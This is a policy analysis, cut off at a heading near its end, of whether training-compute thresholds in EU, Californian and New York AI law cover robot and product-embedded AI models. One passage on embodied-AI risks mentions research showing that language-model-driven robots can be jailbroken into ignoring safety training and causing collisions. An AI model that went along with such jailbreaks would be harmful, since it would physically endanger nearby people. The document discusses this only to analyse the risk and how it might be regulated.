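# Can training-compute thresholds capture the risks of robots and of AI built into products?

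## What compute thresholds measure and what they were meant to catch

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. When a model exceeds the cutoff, the law presumes something about the model or puts duties on the company that trained it. The European Union, California and New York all have such thresholds. Lawmakers set them mostly with the large models behind chatbots in mind. Meanwhile, companies have been putting AI into robots, cars, drones, toys and medical equipment, some of which can hurt people directly.

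The amount of compute used to train a model can be a poor measure of the danger it poses. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a chatbot model from the company xAI, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. That puts Grok 4 above every general compute threshold now in force. A robot arm in a restaurant kitchen can break a cook's wrist, yet the model steering it might have only three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training such a model would plausibly take about 2 × 10²² operations, some five thousand times fewer than Grok 4 and below all of those thresholds.

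### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, used to train a model. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Operations per second measure the speed of a chip. People often confuse the two, and even the CSIS comparison spells out FLOPs as operations "per second".

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses an example to distinguish a chip's speed from the total number of operations it performs. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need roughly a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, and longer in practice because chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data.

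A developer can also estimate the total before switching anything on, from the design of the model and the amount of data. The usual formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A token is a small piece of data: part of a word or, in a robot model, a patch of a camera image or a coded bit of movement. The 6 comes from what happens to each parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters on any one token, and then P should count only the active ones.)

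Training a chatbot model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the kitchen robot's model has three billion parameters and is trained on one trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²². These figures are invented, but small changes to them would not close the two-thousandfold gap. Doubling the robot's training data would still leave a thousandfold gap.

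### Where the lines sit

| Training compute above | Where | What the line marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | A model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | A general-purpose model presumptively poses systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | One part of the definition of a "frontier model" |
| 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | The developer had to report to the federal government |

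The terms "general-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk" come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Systemic risk is large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

The lowest threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is quite low. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes it as roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset, which would be about 17 trillion tokens by the formula above. The European Commission's *General FAQ* does not treat the threshold as a strict cutoff, and allows that some models above it lack real generality and some below it are very general. The FAQ's criterion does not include robot movements among the outputs.

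The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it should do so for ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10²⁴.

California's definition also requires generality. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model must be trained on a broad dataset, be designed for many different tasks, and use more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's amended law, signed in March 2026, closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). As worded, a model built for one narrow task would not meet either state's definition, however large its training run.

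### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the fullest defence of compute thresholds. Their defence rests first on scaling laws, the empirical finding that a general-purpose model's loss (its error in predicting data) falls fairly regularly as training compute increases. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on actual tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on it, so more is at stake when it fails.

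Compute also has practical advantages as a measure. It is a single number that is easy to calculate. Developers can simply train a model to do badly on a capability test, but cutting compute to stay below a threshold will usually make the model weaker. Companies plan large runs in detail before paying for them, so a regulator can ask for tight security around a model before it exists. Cloud companies that rent out the chips could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. Compute also rises with spending. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in computing and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, which keeps university groups and most start-ups below the thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also argues that the burden is limited, because only a few companies can do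 frontier runs, and only once or twice a year.

The claim about outside verification is weaker than the others, at least for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the existing regimes rely on companies' self-reported figures, and that no government has set up an independent technical check. Cloud providers could check the figures, but the laws do not yet rely on them to do so.

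Heim and Koessler attach two limits to their case, and critics of thresholds tend to skip both.

One view is that a compute threshold should work only as a first filter. Crossing it should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results should determine what safeguards the developer needs. Environmental regulators in the United States similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before paying for a full study of the site. The EU AI Act roughly fits this pattern. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, takes a similar view of thresholds in general. Most risks rise gradually, while a threshold is a single cutoff, so any usable threshold is a compromise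 between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

The other limit, which matters more for robots, is that Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds almost exclusively for general-purpose models that might cause large-scale harm to society. Where the danger comes from how someone applies a model, they want rules tied to the application, regardless of compute. They write that across a full framework for AI, "most requirements should not hinge on the amount of training compute". They also accept that some low-compute models could pose serious risks, which they leave partly to other laws.

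They do consider separate thresholds for specialised fields, such as biology, and propose testing whether more compute reliably means more capability, and hence more risk, in the field, and whether the threshold would catch a manageable number of developers. They have doubts about biology on both tests. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would catch a great many laboratories. A threshold low enough to cover the kitchen robot would have the same problem, because a modest company could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²² operations.

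The objection that thresholds miss dangerous robots is therefore weak against thresholds as their defenders describe them, but stronger against anyone who treats a frontier law as the whole of AI safety. California Governor Gavin Newsom worried about that kind of overreliance in 2024, when he vetoed an earlier bill aimed at the largest and most expensive models. In a passage that CSIS quotes, he warned of "a false sense of security" and said that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Heim and Koessler could agree with him about small models and still keep the threshold, provided another law covers those models, though whether one does varies widely between machines.

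### Where the count goes wrong

Training compute has been getting worse as a proxy even for chatbots. The oldest complaint is that researchers keep finding algorithms that reach a given level of ability with less compute, so models under a fixed threshold slowly become as capable as those it used to catch. Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual and that regulators can move the threshold, but it is less obvious whether they should raise or lower it. Lowering it would keep covering models of the same ability, but it would also cover smaller and smaller companies.

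Meanwhile, the compute used to train frontier models has grown. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler identified a handful of models above 10²⁵ FLOP and none officially reported above 10²⁶. By May 2026, Epoch AI's list, as reported by CSIS, had about fifteen models between those thresholds and three above 10²⁶. In late November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed US safety cutoff of 10²⁵ as far too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at around 10²⁷, a hundred times the proposed cutoff.

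A newer difficulty is post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run on a broad mass of data. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to ignore it. In the cases they knew, it usually added about 1% to the compute of the main run and, with one exception, no more than 14%. The exception was Swift, a small robotics model whose later training used about twice as much compute as the first stage. More recent results weaken the case for ignoring post-training. In a 2025 analysis with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that OpenAI had probably built from it by training it to reason at length. The extra training likely used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's main run. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Part of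 that gain came from letting the model think for longer when answering. Epoch AI judged that using the same compute to extend the original training would have changed almost nothing.

The EU and California count post-training compute, but they weight every operation equally, as if each added the same amount of capability. Other compute may not be counted at all. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI finds that current rules typically count the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to train the large one.

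A model can also use compute after training, by working longer on each question, trying many answers and keeping the best, or calling on outside tools such as a web browser. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the EU, US and UK regimes and found that none of them addresses compute at the point of use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) doubts that the EU's phrase about compute used for "training" can be read to cover it, though it gives the Act some credit for its updating powers.

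Ansari and Epoch AI both see some use for thresholds. Ansari would keep them as a pre-screen. Epoch AI notes that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, that auditors can check the figure afterwards, and that the most advanced abilities will probably keep appearing where companies use the most compute. A rough count can still be good enough to decide which models to examine first.

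Most of this argument has little bearing on robots, though. Better accounting would help with models that fall just below a compute threshold but perform like models above it. The kitchen robot's training compute is less than one five-hundredth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and no plausible correction for reasoning training brings it close. Its danger depends heavily on the arm's force, its speed and how near the cook is standing, none of which are included in the compute formula.

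More training compute may even mean less risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledge in a footnote that greater capability can also reduce risk, because a more accurate and robust model fails less often, and they say that nobody can yet tell which effect is larger. Someone might misuse a highly capable chatbot to plan an attack, but the worry with a robot arm is often that its model is not capable enough, in which case more training could make the arm safer.

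### AI in machines and products

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) defines embodied AI as AI systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn by perceiving it and acting in it, such as robots, self-driving cars and autonomous drones. Product-embedded AI is a looser category that covers AI working as part of something sold for another purpose, such as a toy or a medical device. The two categories overlap but differ in how they cause harm. For example, software that reads hospital scans can't physically injure a patient, but it can harm one if a doctor trusts a wrong reading.

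Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four groups. The first is physical risk, which includes deliberate and accidental harm. Researchers have shown that robots running on language models inherit their vulnerability to jailbreaking, in which a cleverly worded request gets a model to ignore its safety training. An attacker could use this to make a robot cause a collision, whereas a jailbroken chatbot produces only text. Accidents can result from a failed part, a badly specified goal, or differences between the real world and the simulation in which a model was trained. One example in the paper is a humanoid robot that fails to understand why a full glass of milk should not go on a tilted table.

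The informational risks are loss of privacy and the spread of false information. Unlike a fixed security camera, a home robot carries cameras and microphones from room to room. The economic risks are lost jobs, wider inequality, and power concentrated among the machines' owners. The social risks are discrimination, unclear responsibility when something goes wrong, lack of trust, unhealthy attachment to machines, and broad changes in how people live.

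Perlo and colleagues describe their list as a combination of existing, emerging and projected risks, so it shows what to look for but gives little evidence of how often any of it happens. It does show that the risks relate to capability in very different ways. They observe that the economic harms may arise because the machines work *too* well. A measure that tracks capability therefore has at least some bearing on those harms, but much less on the glass of milk example.

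### Accidents, attacks and fleets

The physical risks need one more division, because a compute threshold may suit one sort of harm and be useless for another.

An accident in which one machine injures one person is an ordinary product safety problem, addressed through guards, force limits, testing and compensation. The harm is far smaller than the harms that frontier AI laws target. California's law, for example, sets its threshold for catastrophe at around fifty deaths.

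The underlying model's ability matters more when misuse is deliberate, because someone is looking for whatever the machine can be made to do. If a robot runs on another company's large language model, a weakness in that model can affect the robot, so requiring the large developer to test for misuse might make the robot safer too. Such a requirement would not help with a small drone that runs a purpose-built model, because no large developer's model is involved.

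Perlo and colleagues give less attention to harm across a fleet, although they do imagine a swarm of robots that gets stuck and runs people over while trying to free itself. Thousands of machines can run the same software and therefore share its faults. Suppose a flaw causes one injury per million hours of operation. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year would injure someone about once in 500 years, and its owner would consider it safe. A hundred thousand of them would injure about 200 people a year. A bad update, or an intruder with access to the update system, could do more harm, because the machines would all fail at once. Thresholds are meant to anticipate harm on this scale, but the training compute is the same for one robot as for a hundred thousand.

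Three questions apply to any particular machine. Is its model above a compute threshold? If so, does the duty fall on the company that trained the original model, the one that adapted it, or the one whose name is on the robot? And does that duty address the harm the machine could cause? A developer can test a model thoroughly for help with biological weapons, publish the results, and meet every obligation that comes with 10²⁶ operations without measuring how hard the robot's arm hits.

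## Robot control models trained with modest compute

The kitchen robot's figure of 2 × 10²² operations was invented, but it is within the range for real robots. By published estimates, most recent models that control robot arms and humanoids took between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to train. Some are close to the EU's lowest threshold, 10²³, but none with a published estimate reaches 10²⁵.

### From camera image to movement

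Many of these models are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from huge numbers of pictures and web pages to answer questions about images, and train it further on recordings of robots at work.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a cup in the sink. The robot's control model cuts the camera image into small square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, then processes the patches and words together, which lets it connect the word "cup" with the patches that show one. The model then predicts the robot's next movement, whereas a chatbot would predict the next word. The arm moves a little, the camera takes a new picture,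 and the process repeats.

Developers can make a language model produce movements in several ways. OpenVLA, an open model from Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions, treats movements as extra vocabulary. It describes each small motion of the arm with seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each number into 256 steps and gives each step its own token. If the arm could travel up to 5 centimetres either way along an axis, each step would cover about 0.4 millimetres. The model produces seven tokens for each motion, and ordinary software converts them into motor commands.

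π0.5, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, first generates a short phrase naming the next step, such as "pick up the plate". A second, smaller network then starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes into about a second of smooth motion. Helix, from the humanoid maker Figure, splits the work by speed. A large network interprets the scene a few times a second, and a much smaller one sends out movements 200 times a second.

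All three designs contain a network that once generated language, and some still can. Under EU law, this matters more than anything the robot arm does.

### What Epoch AI counted

The best public figures on robot models come from Epoch AI, which gathered models from public lists and experts' suggestions. It kept only models that their developers had tested on a task where a physical robot grips or moves objects, and it could estimate training compute for 26 of them. It then fitted a trend to the 14 that were among the five largest released up to that point. Based on the trend lines, leading robot models used about 1% as much training compute as frontier models in August 2025.

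| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used this many times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | 8,200 |
| Helix | Figure | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10²² | 5,700 |
| OpenVLA | Stanford, Berkeley and others | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4,500 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | Nvidia | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 860 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | – |

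All of these robot models used far less than 1% of Grok 4's training compute, and even GR00T-N1.5 used only about 0.1%. The 1% figure compares two fitted lines, and in 2025 the line for robot models was higher than the compute the actual models used. π0.5, Helix and OpenVLA were too small to be among the 14 models used to fit that line.

The figures would be even smaller if compute were counted more narrowly. Epoch AI includes all the compute ever used to train any parameters that affect what the robot does. Its figure for RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, therefore includes the compute used to train the vision-language model it started from and two earlier models inside that one. Training on robot data usually accounts for a small part of the total. In a subset of ten models, GR00T-N1.5 used the most compute for robot-specific training, about 10²³ FLOP, or roughly a sixth of its total.

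Epoch AI's count also excludes the compute used to produce simulations and generated video, which developers increasingly use to train robots. Nvidia's Cosmos models, which generate video, supplied some of the training data for GR00T-N1, the predecessor of GR00T-N1.5. The largest Cosmos model took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Adding all of those operations to GR00T-N1's 1.4 × 10²³ would make its total more than 20 times as large, but still less than a third of 10²⁵.

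A bigger omission is Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's robot model, which Epoch AI left out because it could not estimate the model's training compute to within a factor of about 30. Google built it from one of its general-purpose Gemini models. The dataset puts the earlier Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting the base model's training, Gemini Robotics might therefore exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold, depending on which Gemini model Google used and how it trained that model. When Epoch AI surveyed papers and industry news in July 2025, it found no convincing evidence of robot training runs larger than those it reported. That finding is more reassuring about companies that train their own models than about companies that can start from a frontier model.

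### Where the trend leads

The fitted line for robot models rises about 4.5-fold a year. It stood at 2.3 × 10²⁴ at the start of August 2025, so its value t years later would be

C(t) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ × 4.5ᵗ

At this pace, a further 4.3-fold increase to 10²⁵ takes almost exactly a year, and a 43-fold increase to 10²⁶ takes about two and a half years. The trend line would therefore have crossed the EU's systemic-risk threshold around August 2026, and would cross California's and New York's around early 2028.

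I would not plan a law around those dates.

In August 2025, the 90% interval around the line runs from 5.7 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁵, a factor of about 20. The upper bound is already above 10²⁵, but at its recent pace the lower bound would not reach 10²⁵ until late 2027. The interval covers only the position of the line, so individual models vary more widely than it suggests.

Some robot control models lie very far from the fitted line. Epoch AI names PaLM-SayCan, a Google system from August 2022, as the one major outlier. It used an unmodified large language model to choose among skills that smaller networks carried out. Because the count includes that language model, PaLM-SayCan's training compute is listed as 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 90 times the line's value at the time. Inner Monologue, a similar system from a month earlier, has the same figure for the same reason, so the fit includes one training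 run twice. CLIPort, a 2021 model, lies about 2,500 times below the line.

The newest models also give the line little support. All three leading models from 2025 fall below it, with GR00T-N1.5 at less than a third of the line's value and GR00T-N1 at about a tenth. By mid-2025, no robot model in the dataset had exceeded the 2022 record, although the line had risen about 85-fold since then. If Nvidia's models grew 4.5-fold a year from GR00T-N1.5, they would reach 10²⁵ in spring 2027. At the same rate, Physical Intelligence's would reach it in the second half of 2028.

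There is little evidence from after August 2025, because few robot companies publish the figures needed to estimate training compute. A rough estimate is possible for π0.6, which Physical Intelligence released in late 2025. It starts from a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²³ FLOP before any robot training. That is a little more than was used for π0.5 and about a hundredth of what the line predicts for August 2026. Other companies may have trained much larger models.

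A robot can also cross the threshold suddenly if it starts consulting a larger model. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works* that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help them understand tasks, and that Elon Musk has described Grok as the future coordinating layer for Tesla's Optimus humanoid. The rule that put PaLM-SayCan far above the threshold would also count a robot that takes its plans from Grok 4 as a 5 × 10²⁶ system, even if the network moving its hands were tiny. The date when robots pass 10²⁵ therefore depends at least as much on which models the count includes as on how fast training compute for robots grows.

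### Why robot models stay small

Epoch AI thinks the main reason for the gap is a shortage of robot data, perhaps together with the limits of the hardware. A lack of money or chips does not explain it very well, because many of the strongest robot systems come from laboratories that also train far larger models. Developers could train chatbots on trillions of words from the web, but there was no similar supply of data on how people move their joints and grip objects during everyday tasks. Even some of the largest public robot datasets are far smaller than the one used for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This explanation is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, since it rests on correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary.

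The way developers collect data makes it plausible that robot control models are trained with modest compute. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist describes the standard method, in which a person remotely controls the robot through the same task hundreds of times and the developer trains a model on the recordings. According to Rivière and Denain, Google DeepMind used 2,000 such demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. On a messier version, with 3,000 demonstrations, it succeeded 40% of the time.

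More compute would not necessarily fix this. A developer with little data can still raise its training compute by making the model larger, but without new data the larger model may not control movement any better. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found something similar when it tested general-purpose models on robot arms. The models did far better when they could pass the motion to a vision-language-action model than when they commanded the arm directly. Even then, the pair did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, except on tasks that model could not do alone, where the strongest general-purpose models helped. For controlling movement, a very large training run on other material was a poor substitute for robot data.

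The data shortage may not last, because developers can get more data from remote operation, ordinary video, simulators or models that generate realistic scenes. If one of these sources works well, large laboratories could train much bigger robot models on the chips they already have, and Epoch AI expects that capabilities could then improve faster. Training compute would also rise, so a threshold might start to identify the leading robot models. But better data could also make a robot much more capable without more compute, and a threshold would not capture that improvement.

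### What the robots can do, and the harm on record

Rivière and Denain graded robots' progress on each task on a scale from early research to commercial production. Robots that mainly navigate, such as delivery robots and underwater inspection vehicles, are already in use. Robots that handle objects are in commercial use mostly where a company can arrange the surroundings to suit them. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for instance, picks and stows thousands of kinds of goods at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people.

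The general-purpose machines are less reliable. Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Robots running π0.5 put away clothes and made beds in homes that were not in the model's training data, though they often failed on the first try. Later work by Physical Intelligence reached 95% on folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

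How impressive this is depends on the test. The roboticist interviewed by Scientific American had designed household challenges that he thought would need a sense of touch, including turning a key in a lock. Physical Intelligence's robots managed them with cameras alone, and he admitted that he had badly underestimated what was possible. But according to Rivière and Denain, the robots' average success rate on those challenges was only about 52%, after the company had collected up to nine hours of recordings for most of the tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that humanoid robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. Robots will do better on tasks that a company has chosen and trained them for than on a broad range of chores.

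None of these percentages is an injury rate. A robot that mishandles a pan of hot oil once in a thousand attempts could put someone in hospital, which makes it more dangerous than one that mishandles one parcel in twenty. Rivière and Denain rate cooking among the least developed household tasks and note that its worst failures carry real risk. Their review measures whether robots finish the job, how fast, and whether they can repeat it elsewhere, but it does not record injuries.

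Public evidence of injuries from robots of this kind is scarce, partly because few of them yet work close to people. The most specific claims come from a lawsuit that Figure's former head of product safety filed against the company in a federal court in California in November 2025. He alleged that he had warned executives the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns. The company replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false.

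These are one side's claims in an employment dispute, and the damage in the refrigerator incident was to a door. Still, they concern the kind of hazard a safety regulator would want to know about, and someone could measure it fairly simply by putting a force sensor in the robot's path.

### Is a robot model general-purpose?

The EU AI Act's rules for AI models apply to a robot model only if it is a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will decide whether a model qualifies. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

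Besides the 10²³ threshold, the criterion requires that a model can generate language, or images or video from text, so robot movements do not count. The Commission emphasizes language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In the Commission's view, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

Several worked examples show how the criterion applies to specialised models. Models trained with 10²⁴ operations to play chess or video games, or to model weather or physical systems, are out of scope because they do not generate the listed outputs and can do only a narrow set of tasks. A speech-transcription model trained with the same amount of compute appears to meet the criterion because it generates text, but it is also out of scope if transcription is all it does well.

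π0.5 fails the compute part of the criterion, at 6.1 × 10²². It can generate some language, since it names each step before acting, but that alone is not enough. The rules could reach it only through the exception for models that fail the criterion but can still competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. One could argue that making a bed, folding a shirt and clearing a table are distinct tasks, and the guidelines do not say how different tasks must be. Against that, all three are slow household handling, and π0.5 is not reliably good at them. It is probably outside the rules, though a successor that could also cook, repair appliances and assemble furniture in any home would have a much stronger claim to generality.

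OpenVLA's estimated training compute, 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, is about 10% above the threshold, but the estimate could easily be off by more than that. The language criterion is just as hard to apply. OpenVLA was built from a language model and still has ordinary words in its vocabulary, but its robot training taught it to respond with movement tokens. The closest example in the guidelines is a sound-effects model that can produce only low-quality speech. The European Commission considers that model out of scope if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. By the same reasoning, OpenVLA should be out of scope too.

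GR00T-N1.5 is the hardest of the three to classify. Its training compute of 5.8 × 10²³ operations is well over the threshold, but as a whole it outputs robot motion, much like the chess and physics examples. However, it contains a vision-language model that can still generate text, which Nvidia left unchanged while training a separate network to produce the movements. Subtracting the roughly 10²³ operations of robot training leaves nearly 5 × 10²³ for the rest, so the vision-language model could well be a general-purpose model itself. In that case, the Act's rules would apply to the part that interprets the scene but not to the part that moves the arm. The rules continue to apply when a company builds a general-purpose model into a larger system, although separate rules for companies that modify another company's model affect who must comply.

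Classifying a robot model as general-purpose would do little for physical safety. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. None of the duties involves testing a robot near a person. The EU leaves such testing largely to machinery law.

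### The 10²⁵ presumption and the power to designate

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have stricter duties. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

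A developer estimates the total training compute before starting its main training run. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving its estimate and explaining how it arrived at it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes two ways of contesting the presumption: the developer can show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Planned safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

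The compute total for this test includes the compute used to train any existing parameters that the developer builds into its model. Unlike Epoch AI's total, it also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly available, even data that the developer later discards. A robot company that relies heavily on generated video could therefore have a higher figure under EU law than in Epoch AI's dataset.

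But the presumption of systemic risk covers only general-purpose models. If a robot model had passed 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2026, as the trend line suggested, it would not automatically have come under the systemic-risk rules. A model that generates only movements and does only a narrow range of tasks is outside those rules even at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP. A separate compute threshold for robotics could remove this obstacle, if someone could justify where to set it.

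The Commission's power to designate models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP is more flexible. Some researchers want the Commission to use it on the biology model ESM3. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. Autonomy and unusual outputs are promising grounds for designating a robot model. The number of users is less promising, because the Act presumes a high impact on the market at 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and most robot makers have far fewer.

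Designation still requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which is a hard standard for a robot model to meet. A model that folds laundry better than any other is at the forefront of robotics, but its capabilities fall far short of those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which write software and prove theorems. The European Commission says the standard will rise as models improve, so a robot model has to catch up with systems that are still getting better.

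The Commission also looks at benchmark scores, but these are harder to get for robots. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that testing needs either real machines, which someone must reset after each attempt, or large simulations, and both are expensive. People also start to game a benchmark once it becomes popular. A regulator can compare two chatbots on thousands of questions in an afternoon, but comparing two robots may take weeks.

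A better argument rests on the word "impact". A bad update to a large fleet could cause widespread harm even if the model were less capable than a frontier chatbot at every other task. The Act's definition of systemic risk partly fits this case. It includes foreseeable effects on public health and safety that can spread at scale, but it ties the risk to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The Commission would first have to show that the robot model was general-purpose, and then that its reach made up for its limited abilities. A manufacturer would have good grounds to object.

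### The threshold under review

The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023, and pressure to change it has come mainly from people worried about chatbots. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, which lets it update parts of a law without reopening the whole text.

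The European Commission's review of the compute threshold has moved slowly. In February 2026, an internal note listed it among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). No new figure had appeared in public reporting through late November.

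Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An open letter urges the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including their compute figures (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

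For robots, the review may be focusing on the wrong part of the law. Raising the threshold would leave robot models further below it, and lowering it to 10²⁴ would make little difference as long as most of them fail the generality test. The criteria for designation offer more room to cover robots, because they take into account autonomy, unusual outputs and the number of people a model reaches. However, the note that prioritized the compute threshold listed work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks that could wait.

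## Robots built on a frontier model by fine-tuning or distillation

A robot company can build on a frontier model instead of training its own from scratch. It can fine-tune the model by giving it some additional robot training, or distill it by using its outputs to train a smaller model. Either way, the company benefits from a training run it probably could never have paid for. Whether EU law counts that run, and who has duties because of it, depends on the method and on whether the company also made the original model.

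### Google's three robot models

Google's Gemini Robotics is the best-known robot model built on a frontier developer's general-purpose model. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google made the first version by further training Gemini 2.0 on robot actions and on embodied reasoning, which means understanding space, objects and physical events.

The latest version, from 30 July 2026, has three models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as the planner. It monitors the room, talks with people, works out the steps of a job and checks the robot's progress. Gemini Robotics 2 turns instructions and camera images into movement. It can control a whole humanoid, which in one demonstration walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 does similar work for two-armed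 robots and is small enough to run on the robot without an internet connection.

Google built the planner by training Gemini 3.5 Flash further on embodied-reasoning tasks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). The planner outputs only text, and developers access it over the internet. The on-device model is based on Gemma, Google's family of smaller models, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). Google trained it on images, text and data from robots' sensors and movements, and it outputs only the numbers that control the robot's movements. Parada's announcement does not name a base model for the main action model.

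Google has not published the training compute for Gemini 3.5 Flash or for any of the three robot models. The two model cards name the type of chip but not how many chips Google used or for how long. They also leave out the number of parameters and training tokens, which the usual formula for estimating compute requires. ER 2 may well inherit more than 10²⁵ operations from its base model, but outsiders can't confirm it.

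### What counts towards the total

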